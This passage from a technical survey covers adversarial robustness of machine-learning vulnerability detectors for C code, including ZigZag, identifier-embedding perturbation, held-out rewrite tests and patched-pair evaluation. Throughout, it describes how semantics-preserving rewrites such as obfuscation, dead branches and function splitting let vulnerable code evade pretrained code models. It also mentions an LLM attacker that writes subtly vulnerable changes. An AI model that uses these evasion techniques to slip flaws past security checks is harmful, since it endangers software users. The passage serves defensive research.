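Inside the model, each token becomes a vector called an embedding. Vectors vary continuously, so the gradient can guide small changes to them just as it does for images. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, applied this to identifiers:

1. Use a parser to find the tokens that belong to variable and function names.
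2. Add a small random vector δ to each of their embeddings, with more noise for names to which the model pays more attention.
3. Calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ in that direction: δ ← Clip(δ + μ · g/‖g‖). Dividing by the length ‖g‖ leaves only the direction, μ sets the size of the step, and Clip keeps the change within a limit ε.
4. Repeat step 3 a few times (three in their experiments), then update the model's weights using the perturbed embeddings.

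This takes several extra passes through the model, but it needs no search over names and produces no new code to compile or check. However, the perturbed vector may not correspond to any real name, and a real renaming may move the vector further than ε allows. Changing the vectors for names also does not represent other rewrites, such as a restructured loop or an unreachable branch. Chen and colleagues tested their models only on unmodified code, so their results do not show whether the training protects against renaming.

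These methods all harden a single classifier, whereas ZigZag changes the objective by training two together.

### Preparing the training data

Robust training usually mixes original and rewritten code so that the detector stays accurate on normal code. The rewritten code should include both vulnerable and safe functions. When Qi and colleagues rewrote only the vulnerable ones, UniXcoder's F1 fell from 72.4% to 64.0% and its recall on unmodified code from 66.6% to 50.4%, though the F1 of the other three models rose slightly. One possible reason for UniXcoder's drop is that the rewrites leave recognisable traces, such as variables named `temp_0`. If these appear mostly in vulnerable training code, a model can learn to treat their absence as a sign of safety. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

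An unbalanced training mix can also make a defence look better than it is. Rath and colleagues selected 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had flagged, set aside 40 for testing, and generated 24,835 rewrites of the other 360. Adding 85% of these rewrites to the training set reduced the number of test functions that evaded detection from 19 (47.5%) to 3 (7.5%). Although they call this adversarial training, it is closer to data augmentation because they generated the rewrites in advance and did not select them by loss.

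All the added samples were vulnerable, and they made up 49% of the enlarged training set. Fewer attacks might evade a detector trained on such a set simply because it flags more code of every kind. Rath and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor a false-positive rate for the retrained model, so readers can't rule this out. The 85% share was also the one that worked best on those same 40 functions, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

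#### Keeping related code together

No version of a test function should appear in the training set. Suppose an evaluator makes five rewrites of every function, mixes them with the originals, and assigns a random 80% of the collection to training. For any version in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The detector could then do well by recognising functions it has already seen.

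The evaluator should therefore split the functions into training and test sets before rewriting them. Qi and colleagues did this and rewrote only the training set. Duan and colleagues likewise used separate sets of functions for fine-tuning and testing.

Vulnerability datasets often contain duplicates even before anyone rewrites the code. Kaniewski and colleagues list high duplication rates among the datasets' known problems, and Curto (2025), in *AI-Driven Software Security*, names duplication as one cause of over-optimistic results. Near-copies should stay on the same side of the train-test split, and so should a vulnerable function and its patched version.

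#### Updating the attacks

The rewrite that causes the largest loss can change as the model trains, so the strict objective requires a new search after every model update. A compromise that takes less computation is to repeat the search only after each pass through the training set, or to prepare the structural changes once and update only the names.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that updating the attacks helps. They trained a detector based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B against a language model that wrote code changes with hidden weaknesses. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe code that the detector correctly passes. On four applications not seen in training, the detector scored 64.8% when the attacker kept learning, 60.8% when the attacker stayed fixed, and 59.3% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

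Their attacker writes new vulnerable changes instead of rewriting one function, so the four-point difference may not apply to semantics-preserving rewrites. The improvement was also much larger on the application used for training, where balanced accuracy rose from 74.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 87.0%, so much of what the detector learned may be specific to that application.

#### Computing cost

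Generating simple rewrites takes little computing time. Qi and colleagues produced 3.2 million in 33 hours on one workstation, or about 27 per second. Training on them takes more, since doubling the training set roughly doubles the time for each pass.

Thorough validation can take even longer. Pahwa and colleagues count a change only if it builds, passes the application's tests and behaves as labelled when they run an exploit against it. These checks, rather than their machine's four data-centre GPUs, limited the speed of training. To save time, they made four training passes over each batch of checked changes.

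### Effects on clean accuracy

Robust training does not always make a detector worse on ordinary code. Chen and colleagues measured large improvements on BigVul from perturbing identifier embeddings. Their models predict the type of weakness and find the vulnerable lines, a different task from labelling a function vulnerable or safe. Top-10 accuracy is the share of cases in which at least one of the model's ten highest-ranked lines is truly vulnerable.

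| Model | Weakness-type F1, without → with | Top-10 line accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 59.7% → 72.8% | 62.1% → 73.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.6% → 73.9% | 65.2% → 77.4% |
| CodeT5 | 64.3% → 74.8% | 69.4% → 81.1% |

For CodeT5, the weakness-type F1 was 73.4% with a perturbation size (ε) of 0.01, 74.8% at 0.02 and 71.1% at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.05 to excessive noise. The perturbations may help on clean code because they discourage the model from memorising particular names, which matters most for types of weakness with few examples.

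Duan and colleagues studied detectors that label whole functions. They fine-tuned these detectors on the original training data plus rewrites from their STRIKE attack and found no noticeable loss of performance on unmodified code. The detectors also resisted several attacks better than models fine-tuned on rewrites from other methods, although the test used a fixed set of adversarial examples.

These studies use different models, tasks, data and rewrites, so they do not establish how much robust training typically reduces clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can rise if the original training set was small or repetitive, because the rewrites add variety. It can fall if the detector relied on names or layout that predicted the label in the test data, because robust training makes those clues less useful. A defender should therefore measure clean recall and the false-positive rate before and after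 training, on the same untouched test set.

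## The ZigZag method of training two classifiers together

Li and colleagues published ZigZag in 2021 as the first robust-training method designed for vulnerability detectors. To their knowledge, nobody had studied adversarial examples in this field before. ZigZag gives a detector two classifiers that share features. It alternates between training the classifiers to disagree about rewritten code and adjusting the features until the classifiers agree again.

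This is a min-max objective like the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, but it maximizes over classifiers instead of rewrites. The defender generates all the rewritten code before training starts, and training does not search for rewrites that are harder to classify.

### The programs and the damage before hardening

Li and colleagues needed programs that compile so a tool could rewrite them automatically. They collected vulnerable C files reported to the US National Vulnerability Database before 2017, together with their patches, and added test programs from SARD. The resulting 6,803 programs contain 6,865 vulnerable functions and 10,843 safe ones. Including the rewritten versions, the totals are 50,562 vulnerable functions and 80,043 safe ones.

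They assigned a random 80% of the programs to training and rewrote the rest for testing, so no version of a test program appeared in the training set. However, a vulnerable program and its patched version can count as two programs, so a random split may put one in training and the other in testing.

Li and colleagues rewrote the code using eight transformations from Tigress, a tool that transforms C source code, applying them one at a time. The transformations replace text strings with function calls, reorder or add arguments, flatten control flow, and merge or split functions. Li and colleagues chose these eight because they did not consider them obfuscation. That is debatable, since Tigress's developers call the tool an obfuscator, and flattening hides a function's branches.

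The experiment covered four detectors. The slice-based detector from *SySeVR* uses a recurrent network, and the other three examined whole functions. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the original test programs, and the second is for those programs and their rewritten versions together.

| Detector | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices) | 7.0% → 19.9% | 9.9% → 68.1% | 88.1% → 35.7% |
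| Convolutional network on tokens | 10.5% → 41.6% | 18.8% → 49.9% | 82.1% → 47.0% |
| Recurrent network on tokens | 7.3% → 38.7% | 12.0% → 46.3% | 88.2% → 50.6% |
| Recurrent network on syntax trees | 7.3% → 37.7% | 12.4% → 45.9% | 88.0% → 51.3% |

SySeVR missed the most vulnerabilities after rewriting but raised the fewest false alarms. Li and colleagues suspect that it is more sensitive to changes because a slice contains less code than a function.

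After Tigress rewrote the code, two detectors distinguished vulnerable code from safe code so poorly that their false-positive rates exceeded their recall. When Tigress merged functions, SySeVR flagged 22.3% of the vulnerable code and 24.0% of the safe code. When Tigress split functions at the top level, the convolutional network flagged 42.4% of the vulnerable code and 58.3% of the safe code.

### How the training works

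ZigZag treats a detector as a feature generator F, which turns a piece of code into a vector of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that vector into a probability that the code is vulnerable. It uses one feature generator with two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, which have the same design but different starting weights. For a piece of code x, the classifiers output the probabilities c₁(x) and c₂(x).

The training data consists of the original code X and the rewritten code X′. As before, y is the label and E stands for an average.

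1. **Learn from the original code.** Adjust F, C₁ and C₂ to minimise the classification loss L_c(X), which is the sum of two averages, one for each classifier: E[−y ln c₁(x) − (1 − y) ln(1 − c₁(x))] and the same expression with c₂. Both classifiers now label almost all the original code correctly, but they still make many mistakes on rewritten code.
2. **Push the classifiers apart.** Keep F fixed. Collect the hard examples X″, meaning the rewritten code that at least one classifier gets wrong, and measure the disagreement on them as L_h(X″) = E|c₁(x) − c₂(x)|. Then adjust C₁ and C₂ to minimise L_c(X) − L_h(X″). The first term keeps both classifiers accurate on original code, and the minus sign rewards them for disagreeing on hard examples.
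3. **Bring them back together.** Keep C₁ and C₂ fixed, and adjust F to minimise E|c₁(x) − c₂(x)| over all the rewritten code in X′.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3.** For SySeVR, Li and colleagues did this eight times.

The following invented scores are for one rewritten function that is still vulnerable. The threshold is 0.4, which Li and colleagues used for SySeVR.

| Stage | c₁ | c₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
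| After step 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After step 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| After step 3, if it goes well | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| After step 3, if it goes badly | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The last two rows have the same loss in step 3, although the detector catches the flaw in one and misses it in the other. The loss functions use the labels of rewritten code only to pick the hard examples, so they never directly reward a correct answer on that code.

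ZigZag pushes the detector towards the right answer indirectly. Both classifiers are accurate on original code, so they reliably agree in the regions of feature space that original code occupies. Moving a rewritten function into one of those regions removes their disagreement about it. Ideally, the rewritten function ends up near the function it came from, but the loss does not require this.

#### The same scheme for images

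*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) had already used this three-step scheme to help an image classifier trained on labelled pictures from one source work on unlabelled pictures from another. It measures disagreement by averaging |p₁ − p₂| over all classes. With two classes, both differences are equal, so the average is the same |c₁(x) − c₂(x)| that ZigZag uses. Li and colleagues do not cite this work. Their main change is to push the classifiers apart only on hard examples instead of on all the new data.

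Saito and colleagues had no labels to train on for the new pictures, but a defender who generates valid rewrites knows their labels. An obvious variant of ZigZag would therefore add an ordinary classification loss on the rewritten code.

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues motivated the image method. Translated to code, it says that

error on rewritten code ≤ error on original code + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers can differ between original and rewritten code, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier on both kinds of code. Step 1 reduces the error on original code. Steps 2 and 3 find a large disagreement on rewritten code and reduce it, which approximates reducing d.

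Saito and colleagues assume that λ is small. That assumption could fail for code if the features leave out what distinguishes a vulnerable function from a safe one, because no classifier could then do well on either original or rewritten code. The theorem also covers only the average error on one population of rewritten code, so it gives no guarantee for the worst rewrite of a particular function or for a type of rewrite missing from that population.

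### Why two classifiers might beat augmentation

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained each detector in the usual way on the same original and rewritten programs. They call this conventional adversarial training, but it is data augmentation, like the method of Rath and colleagues.

Augmentation makes the features of original and rewritten code similar, but they argue that it leaves many examples close to the decision boundary, which separates the features a classifier labels vulnerable from those it labels safe. A small change to one of these examples can change its label. ZigZag moves the two classifiers' boundaries apart and then trains the features so that both classifiers give the same label. Code on which they agree lies outside the gap between the boundaries, so the hope is that rewriting it will be less likely to change its label.

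They also argue that an attacker has to fool both classifiers. This holds for both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms only if the classifiers agree. When the classifiers disagree, the detector has to give one verdict. Flagging the code if either classifier does makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms, while requiring both to flag it has the opposite effect. Ensembles of separate detectors face the same choice.

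### Results for the hardened detectors

Li and colleagues trained the augmented and ZigZag detectors on three types of rewrite and tested them on all eight, along with the original test programs. The results for SySeVR were:

| | Original | Augmented | ZigZag |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 19.9% | about 15–16% | 8.4% |
| False-negative rate | 68.1% | about 32% | 19.2% |
| F1 | 35.7% | 69.8% | 81.7% |
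| Training time | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Time per test example | 0.029 seconds | 0.029 seconds | 0.032 seconds |

The figures for the augmented detector are approximate because Li and colleagues give them as differences from the other two detectors, and the two sets of differences do not match exactly.

ZigZag's false-negative rate was 12.9 points lower than augmentation's and 49 points lower than the original detector's. Augmentation alone achieved nearly three quarters of that 49-point reduction, so most of the improvement came from the rewritten training data. Augmentation lowered the false-positive rate by only about four points, and ZigZag lowered it by about seven more.

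These results do not show which part of ZigZag caused the extra gain. Unlike augmentation, ZigZag uses a second classifier, singles out hard examples and trains for longer. A fairer comparison would include an augmented detector with two classifiers and the same 11.5 hours of training.

ZigZag took 4.6 times as long to train as the original detector, on a workstation with two graphics cards. The extra training time is modest for a network of this size, but the same multiple would matter much more for a language model with billions of parameters. Checking code took only about 10% longer.

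All four detectors improved on the rewritten test set, though three lost some clean recall:

| Detector with ZigZag | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 | Clean recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices) | 8.4% | 19.2% | 81.7% | 90.1% → 89.1% |
| Convolutional network on tokens | 21.4% | 29.5% | 69.5% | 81.2% → 82.1% |
| Recurrent network on tokens | 17.8% | 22.7% | 75.8% | 88.0% → 83.5% |
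| Recurrent network on syntax trees | 16.8% | 21.1% | 77.3% | 87.6% → 85.5% |

SySeVR had the best trade-off. On the original code, its recall fell by one point, but its false-positive rate fell from 7.0% to 2.2%, so its F1 rose from 88.1% to 92.0%. The recurrent network on tokens lost 4.5 points of recall on the original code, and its false-positive rate there did not fall. A defender would have to decide whether better resistance to rewriting is worth missing more flaws in code that has not been rewritten.

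Li and colleagues also ran three conventional tools on the same test set. VUDDY, which looks for near-copies of known vulnerable functions, missed 93.2% of the vulnerable code but wrongly flagged only 1.9% of the safe code. Rewriting would naturally defeat such a search. The commercial scanner Checkmarx missed 58.5% of the vulnerable code. The open-source scanner Flawfinder missed 77.1% and wrongly flagged 62.8% of the safe code. The comparison does not separate the effect of rewriting on these two scanners from the errors they would make on ordinary code.

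### Known and unknown rewrites

The training set included three types of rewrite. One reordered or added arguments, and two split blocks of code into new functions in different ways. The other five types appeared only in testing. The table gives SySeVR's false-negative rate for each type.

| Rewrite | In ZigZag's training? | Original | ZigZag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Reorder or add arguments | Yes | 67.9% | 15.7% |
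| Split a block | Yes | 76.8% | 19.6% |
| Split a block, then split the new calls | Yes | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| Replace strings with function calls | No | 66.4% | 19.1% |
| Flatten control flow | No | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Merge functions | No | 77.7% | 21.7% |
| Merge functions and flatten them | No | 78.6% | 21.6% |
| Split top-level statements | No | 77.5% | 21.7% |

On average, the false-negative rate was only 2.8 percentage points higher for unknown rewrites than for known ones. The convolutional network's average rate was slightly lower for unknown rewrites (30.7%) than for known ones (33.3%).

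Li and colleagues then trained SySeVR with other selections of three, four and six types of rewrite. On average, these detectors and the first had a false-negative rate only 0.9 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on all eight.

These results suggest that ZigZag learned something general about rewritten code, which conflicts with Risse and Böhme's later finding that the gains from augmentation did not carry over to other types of rewrite. The results may differ partly because ZigZag's unknown rewrites were not very different from the known ones. Splitting top-level statements is obviously related to splitting a block, but all eight rewrites also share a less visible feature.

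Tigress reads C code through a library called CIL, which simplifies a program before any transformation begins. According to the developers of the program analyser Goblint, who maintain a version of CIL, the library reduces all loops to a single form, gives every function an explicit `return`, turns array arguments into pointers and writes out all type conversions. Li and colleagues' example of a split function has traces of this simplification, since a `for` loop became a `while` loop, which splitting does not require.

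If every rewritten program has these traces, a detector trained on any three types has already been trained on part of what changes in the other five. The traces could also explain why all eight types did similar damage to the original SySeVR. Replacing strings raised the false-negative rate to 66.4%, even though it should barely affect a function that contains no strings. This explanation is an inference, which an evaluator could test by passing the original programs through CIL without rewriting them and measuring how many vulnerabilities the original detector then misses.

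The size of the training set raises another doubt. The training programs contain 4,079 vulnerable functions, so the originals and three rewritten versions of each should give about 16,300 vulnerable examples. Li and colleagues report 26,181. Some of the difference could arise because splitting a function may produce more than one vulnerable piece. But if any of the other five types entered the training set, those types were not unknown to the detector.

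### The 19 real vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues also tested vulnerabilities in FFmpeg 2.8.2, Wireshark 2.0.5 and OpenSSL 1.1.0. These became known between 2017 and 2019, after the real-world flaws in the training data. Rewriting the code could hide 19 of them from the original SySeVR (five in FFmpeg, nine in Wireshark and five in OpenSSL). The ZigZag version flagged each of the 19 in at least one of the rewritten forms that had evaded the original.

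However, 12 of the 19 vulnerabilities could still evade the hardened detector in another form. The paper's lists contain 73 combinations of a vulnerability and a rewrite that evaded the original detector, and ZigZag caught 54 of them (74%). But an attacker who could choose among the same rewrites would still hide those 12 vulnerabilities, or 63% of the total.

The gap between known and unknown rewrites was also wider here than in the main test. ZigZag missed 3 of the 20 combinations with a known type of rewrite (15%) and 16 of the 53 with an unknown one (30%). These counts are small, and several combinations involve the same vulnerability, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

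The other three detectors did worse. After ZigZag training, rewriting could still hide 6 of 8 vulnerabilities from the convolutional network, 9 of 10 from the recurrent network on tokens and 11 of 12 from the recurrent network on syntax trees. The totals differ because each list includes only the vulnerabilities that had evaded that detector's original version. The lists also include only the rewrites that had worked before, so they would not reveal any new weakness the training introduced.

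### Untested attacks and variants

The experiments did not include an attacker who targets the hardened detector. Tigress applied each transformation without using the detector's output, so the 19.2% false-negative rate is an average over prepared rewrites rather than the result of searching for ones that evade detection. An attacker could try several versions of each function, combine transformations, or look for code that both classifiers label safe. Judging by the 12 vulnerabilities that still evaded detection, even the simplest approach, trying each transformation in turn, would often work.

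All the rewrites came from one tool and change the code heavily. Li and colleagues leave open whether ZigZag also protects against small edits, such as an added comment or a branch that never runs. ZigZag succeeded against restructured functions, but a detector can learn to handle split functions and still associate an early `return` with safety, especially if the original training code already contains that association.

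They also ask whether three or more classifiers would make the detector more robust. *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Kim and Wang, 2021) extends the method of Saito and colleagues to any number of classifiers for image classification. Three usually gave the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. That work adapted classifiers to new images rather than defending them against an attacker, so a third classifier might not help a vulnerability detector in the same way.

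The 2021 experiments tested four detectors, all recurrent or convolutional networks trained only on C code. They did not include code transformers or larger language models. ZigZag needs only a feature generator and two classifiers, so a defender could use it with a transformer. The gains measured on SySeVR may not carry over, however, because a transformer starts with different features, learned from a large body of general code, and may have different weaknesses.

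## Testing on unseen rewrites and on patched code

An attacker may use rewrites that the defender never trained on. Risse and Böhme therefore tested detectors on held-out rewrites, types that appear in testing but never in training. They also tested whether a detector's prediction changes when a developer repairs the flaw. Six code transformers did badly on both tests. Their poor results on held-out rewrites conflict with ZigZag's good results on unknown rewrites.

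### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

The test needs a training set, a test set and a list of semantics-preserving rewrites.

1. Train a detector on the original training set and measure its score on the original test set. This score is the baseline.
2. Apply one rewrite to every function in the test set and measure how far the detector's score falls.
3. Apply the same rewrite to every function in the training set, train a new detector, and test it on the rewritten test set from step 2.
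4. Test the new detector on copies of the test set that have undergone each of the other rewrites.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every rewrite, and average the changes from the baseline.

If the new detectors do much better in step 3 than in step 4, they have overfitted to the rewrite in their training data. Step 3 replaces the original training code with rewritten code, whereas data augmentation usually keeps the original and adds rewritten copies.

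Risse and Böhme used 11 rewrites. One renames the parameters, one reorders them, and one renames the function. Four insert whitespace, a comment, code that never runs, or a comment containing code from the training set. Three remove all comments, move the function's body into a new function, or add a second function and call it. The eleventh picks one of these ten at random for each function.

With 11 rewrites, each model needs 12 training runs per dataset, and step 4 covers 110 pairs of training and test rewrites. The models were UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBART. The metric was accuracy on Devign, where 45.6% of the functions are vulnerable, and F1 on the VulDeePecker dataset, where 28.7% are.

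UniXcoder's results on Devign show how the calculation works:

| Training code | Test code | Change from baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | – | 0.693 |
| Original | Rewritten | −0.043 | 0.650 |
| Rewritten in the same way | Rewritten | −0.011 | 0.682 |
| Rewritten in a different way | Rewritten | −0.050 | 0.643 |

Rewriting the code lowered UniXcoder's score by 0.043. A detector that called every function safe would score about 0.544 on this dataset. UniXcoder's original score was 0.149 higher, and rewriting removed 29% of that advantage. Training on the tested rewrite restored 0.032 of the lost 0.043, or 74%, but training on a different rewrite increased the drop by 0.007, or 16%.

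Across the six models, training on the tested rewrite restored an average of 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. Training on a different rewrite made these losses 30.2% and 77.5% larger, respectively, than with no augmentation.

These percentages exaggerate the harm. The mean loss on VulDeePecker grew from 0.043 to 0.059, an increase of only 37%. The 77.5% figure averages the models' percentage increases, so models that had lost very little to begin with affect it heavily. CoTexT's loss, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. Training on a different rewrite increased the loss for all six models on Devign and for four of the six on VulDeePecker. This is good evidence that such training does not help, but weaker evidence that it does harm, because most of the increases were small.

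#### What the averages leave out

Adding whitespace, removing comments and renaming each lowered every model's accuracy on Devign by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a second function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. An attacker would choose the most damaging rewrite, so the average over all 11 rewrites understates the risk.

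Accuracy also counts missed vulnerabilities and false alarms together. On Devign, mean recall rose by 0.023 when the training and test rewrites differed, while the mean false-positive rate rose by 0.053. These figures are hard to interpret because the reported rates do not fit the reported accuracies. UniXcoder's recall of 78.7% and false-positive rate of 14.2% on the original test set would imply an accuracy of about 83%, not the reported 69.3%. Risse and Böhme took each model's best accuracy from ten passes through the training data. If they did the same for the other measures, the best recall and the best false-positive rate may come from different passes. The experiment therefore shows that the gains from training did not carry over to different rewrites, but it does not show how many more vulnerabilities an attacker could hide.

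#### Mixing many rewrites

Risse and Böhme also trained on a mixture of rewrites. They left out one of the ten basic rewrites, applied a randomly chosen one of the other nine to each training function, and tested on the omitted one. For all six models, this recovered some of the lost accuracy on Devign. The mixture worked better than training on a single rewrite other than the tested one, but not as well as training on the tested rewrite itself.

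Part of this recovery may come from similarities between the rewrites. For instance, when the ordinary comment is left out, the mixture still includes comments that contain code. A stricter test would leave out a whole family of rewrites, such as all those that add or remove comments. Even so, the mixture is a better defence than any single rewrite when the defender can't predict what the attacker will use.

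### Why ZigZag's results were better

The main reason for the difference must lie in the data, the models or the rewrites, not in ZigZag's two classifiers. Li and colleagues also trained SySeVR with ordinary augmentation on three types of rewrite, and its false-negative rate on the full test set fell by 35.6 percentage points. The original detector missed about 74% of the vulnerable code under those three types. Catching all of it would explain the whole improvement only if the three types made up almost half of the test set, but they were three of nine groups, counting the original code. Some of the improvement therefore almost certainly came from rewrites outside the training set.

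Li and colleagues kept the original programs in their training data and added three kinds of rewrite. In their main test, Risse and Böhme replaced all the training code with one kind of rewrite. If every training function has an added comment, the detector never sees the same function with and without it, so it gets little practice at ignoring the difference. The mixture experiment supports this explanation, since more variety in training improved the results on the same models and data.

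Rewriting lowered SySeVR's F1 by 52 points, whereas the transformers lost an average of only 2.5 points of accuracy on Devign. If training on rewritten code made a detector three points worse in general, that loss would hardly matter where the training also recovered 40 points, but it would outweigh any possible benefit where rewriting had removed only 2.5. The two experiments could therefore lead to opposite conclusions even if training had the same side effects in both.

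Unlike ZigZag's networks, the transformers were pretrained on between 2.3 million and 680 million pieces of code before being trained to find vulnerabilities. They may therefore have already learned many ways of writing the same thing, leaving less for augmentation to teach. Neither study ran its test on the other's models, so the effect of the architecture is unknown.

**Shared side effects.** All of ZigZag's rewrites came from Tigress, which first simplifies every program with the CIL library. According to *CIL* (Necula, McPeak and colleagues, 2002), the library reduces all loops to one form, replaces conditional expressions with separate statements, puts each assignment or function call in its own instruction, moves type declarations to the start of the program, and renames variables where necessary to merge nested scopes.

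Consider this loop, which adds up an array but counts each zero as one:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i] ? a[i] : 1;
```

Following those rules by hand gives something like this:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i])
        tmp = a[i];
    else
        tmp = 1;
    total = total + tmp;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Training on this style of C in three of the rewrites could have helped ZigZag with the other five, though no source confirms that it did. Risse and Böhme's rewrites have no such common element, so training on added comments, for example, does not prepare a model for reordered parameters.

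The training data and the shared side effects seem the most likely reasons. The mixture experiment directly supports the training data explanation, but the role of side effects is still an inference. An evaluator could separate the two by training one transformer on the original code and several Tigress rewrites, then testing it separately on other Tigress rewrites and on similar rewrites from a tool that does not use CIL. If the detector did well only on the Tigress rewrites, it would have learned the tool's style. Until someone runs this experiment, good results on held-out rewrites from the training tool are weak evidence of protection against other tools.

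### Ignoring rewrites but noticing repairs

A detector can pass every rewriting test without being able to recognise a vulnerability. An evaluator can expose this by testing it on patched twins, the repaired versions of vulnerable functions. Each twin is nearly identical to the original but safe, so the detector should change its verdict.

The table compares three hypothetical detectors on four versions of `read_packet`, a function that copies a packet of any length into a 64-byte buffer. The comparison shows why it is necessary to test on both unseen rewrites and patched code.

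| Version of `read_packet` | Correct verdict | Detector that flags everything | Detector that trusts any early `return` | Detector that evaluates the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Variables renamed | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| `if (0 == 1) return;` added | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | **Safe** | Vulnerable |
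| `if (length > 64) return;` added | Safe | **Vulnerable** | Safe | Safe |

The detector that flags everything passes all the rewriting tests and fails only on the repaired version. The detector that treats code with any early `return` as safe classifies the repaired version correctly but misclassifies the one with the useless branch. Only the third detector classifies all four versions correctly. The last two versions each differ from the original by one short statement, and whether the code is vulnerable depends on what that statement does.

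A detector that flags everything gets perfect scores on the standard measures of evasion. Its recall is 100%, and no rewrite can turn a correct alarm into a miss, so its attack success rate is zero and its complete resistance is 100%. Its false-positive rate is also 100%. Any training method that makes a detector flag more code moves it closer to this extreme, so a lower attack success rate is weak evidence of better resistance unless the false-positive rate is also measured on similar code.

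#### The test with patched twins

For their second test, Risse and Böhme took the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, which come from FFmpeg and QEMU, and retrieved the version of each from after the commit that fixed it. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half repaired. They kept Devign's split between training and test sets. They trained each model once on the standard data and once on the pairs, then tested both versions on both kinds of data.

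| Training data | Test data | Mean accuracy of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.657 |
| Standard | Pairs | 0.434 |
| Pairs | Pairs | 0.598 |
| Pairs | Standard | 0.559 |

After standard training, mean accuracy fell from 0.657 on the standard test set to 0.434 on the pairs, where random guessing would score 0.5. The best model on the pairs, VulBERTa, reached 0.527. Training on pairs raised mean accuracy on the pairs to 0.598, but those detectors scored 0.559 on the standard test set, barely above the score of about 0.544 for calling every function safe.

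Accuracy on pairs has a simple interpretation. Let C be the share of pairs for which both verdicts are right, and R the share for which both are wrong. In the latter, the detector passes the vulnerable function and flags the repaired one. In all other pairs, the two functions get the same verdict, which is right for one of them. Therefore

accuracy = C + (1 − C − R)/2 = 1/2 + (C − R)/2

A detector that always gives both functions in a pair the same verdict scores 0.5, whether it flags everything or nothing. A score of 0.434 means that the share of pairs with both verdicts wrong exceeds the share with both right by 13.2 percentage points, so the detector got both verdicts wrong on at least 13% of the pairs.

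CodeBERT scored 0.294 on the pairs, so reversing all its verdicts would give an accuracy of 0.706, higher than the best score of 0.616 among the six models after training on pairs. This is harder to explain than a failure to notice repairs, and Risse and Böhme do not explain why standard training would produce a detector that gets so many pairs backwards. It is safer to conclude that the models could not recognise repairs than that detectors generally mistake repaired code for vulnerable code and vice versa.

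Wrong labels can't account for the low scores either. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. If a function labelled vulnerable is actually safe, a perfect detector will call both functions in the pair safe and be marked wrong on one. Even with 23% to 32% of the pairs mislabelled in this way, it would score between 0.84 and 0.885.

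### Contrastive training on repaired code

Contrastive training rewards a model for giving similar vectors to functions with the same label and different vectors to functions with opposite labels. Two studies from late 2026 used it to train models to compare vulnerable functions directly with their patched versions.

#### PatchCon

Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, trained CodeBERT on four kinds of pair. Two vulnerable functions, or two safe ones, should have similar vectors. A vulnerable function and an unrelated safe one should have different vectors, and so should a vulnerable function and its patched twin. The total loss is

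L = L_class + λ (L_pull + L_push)

L_class is the usual classification loss, L_pull rewards similar vectors for functions with the same label, and λ is 0.01. L_push is the average, over pairs with opposite labels, of

w · ln(1 + exp((s − m)/τ))

Here s is the similarity of the two vectors, m is a margin and τ is 0.07. The penalty is close to zero when s is well below m, and grows almost linearly with s above m. The weight w is 2 for patched twins and 1 for unrelated functions, so training pushes twins apart more strongly.

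Lu and colleagues used PairVul-Linux, a dataset of 4,314 vulnerable Linux kernel functions and their repaired versions. In the 432 test pairs, 45.1% of the repairs changed only one or two lines. The table gives the results for PatchCon, two ordinary models and DELTA, an earlier contrastive method that gives repaired versions no extra weight. The false-positive rate is the share of repaired functions that a model flags as vulnerable.

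| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeBERT | 92.4% | 88.9% | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| DELTA | 67.1% | 52.5% | 20.6% | 46.5% | 26.9% | 6.0% |
| PatchCon | 60.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% |

UniXcoder caught every vulnerability but also flagged all but 2 of the 432 repaired functions. If it still caught every vulnerability after the code was rewritten, the attack success rate against it would be zero. PatchCon got both verdicts right for 32.6% of the pairs, compared with 20.6% for DELTA and 4.9% for ordinary CodeBERT. However, PatchCon's recall was 31.5 points lower than ordinary CodeBERT's, so it would rank last of the four if judged only on missed vulnerabilities.

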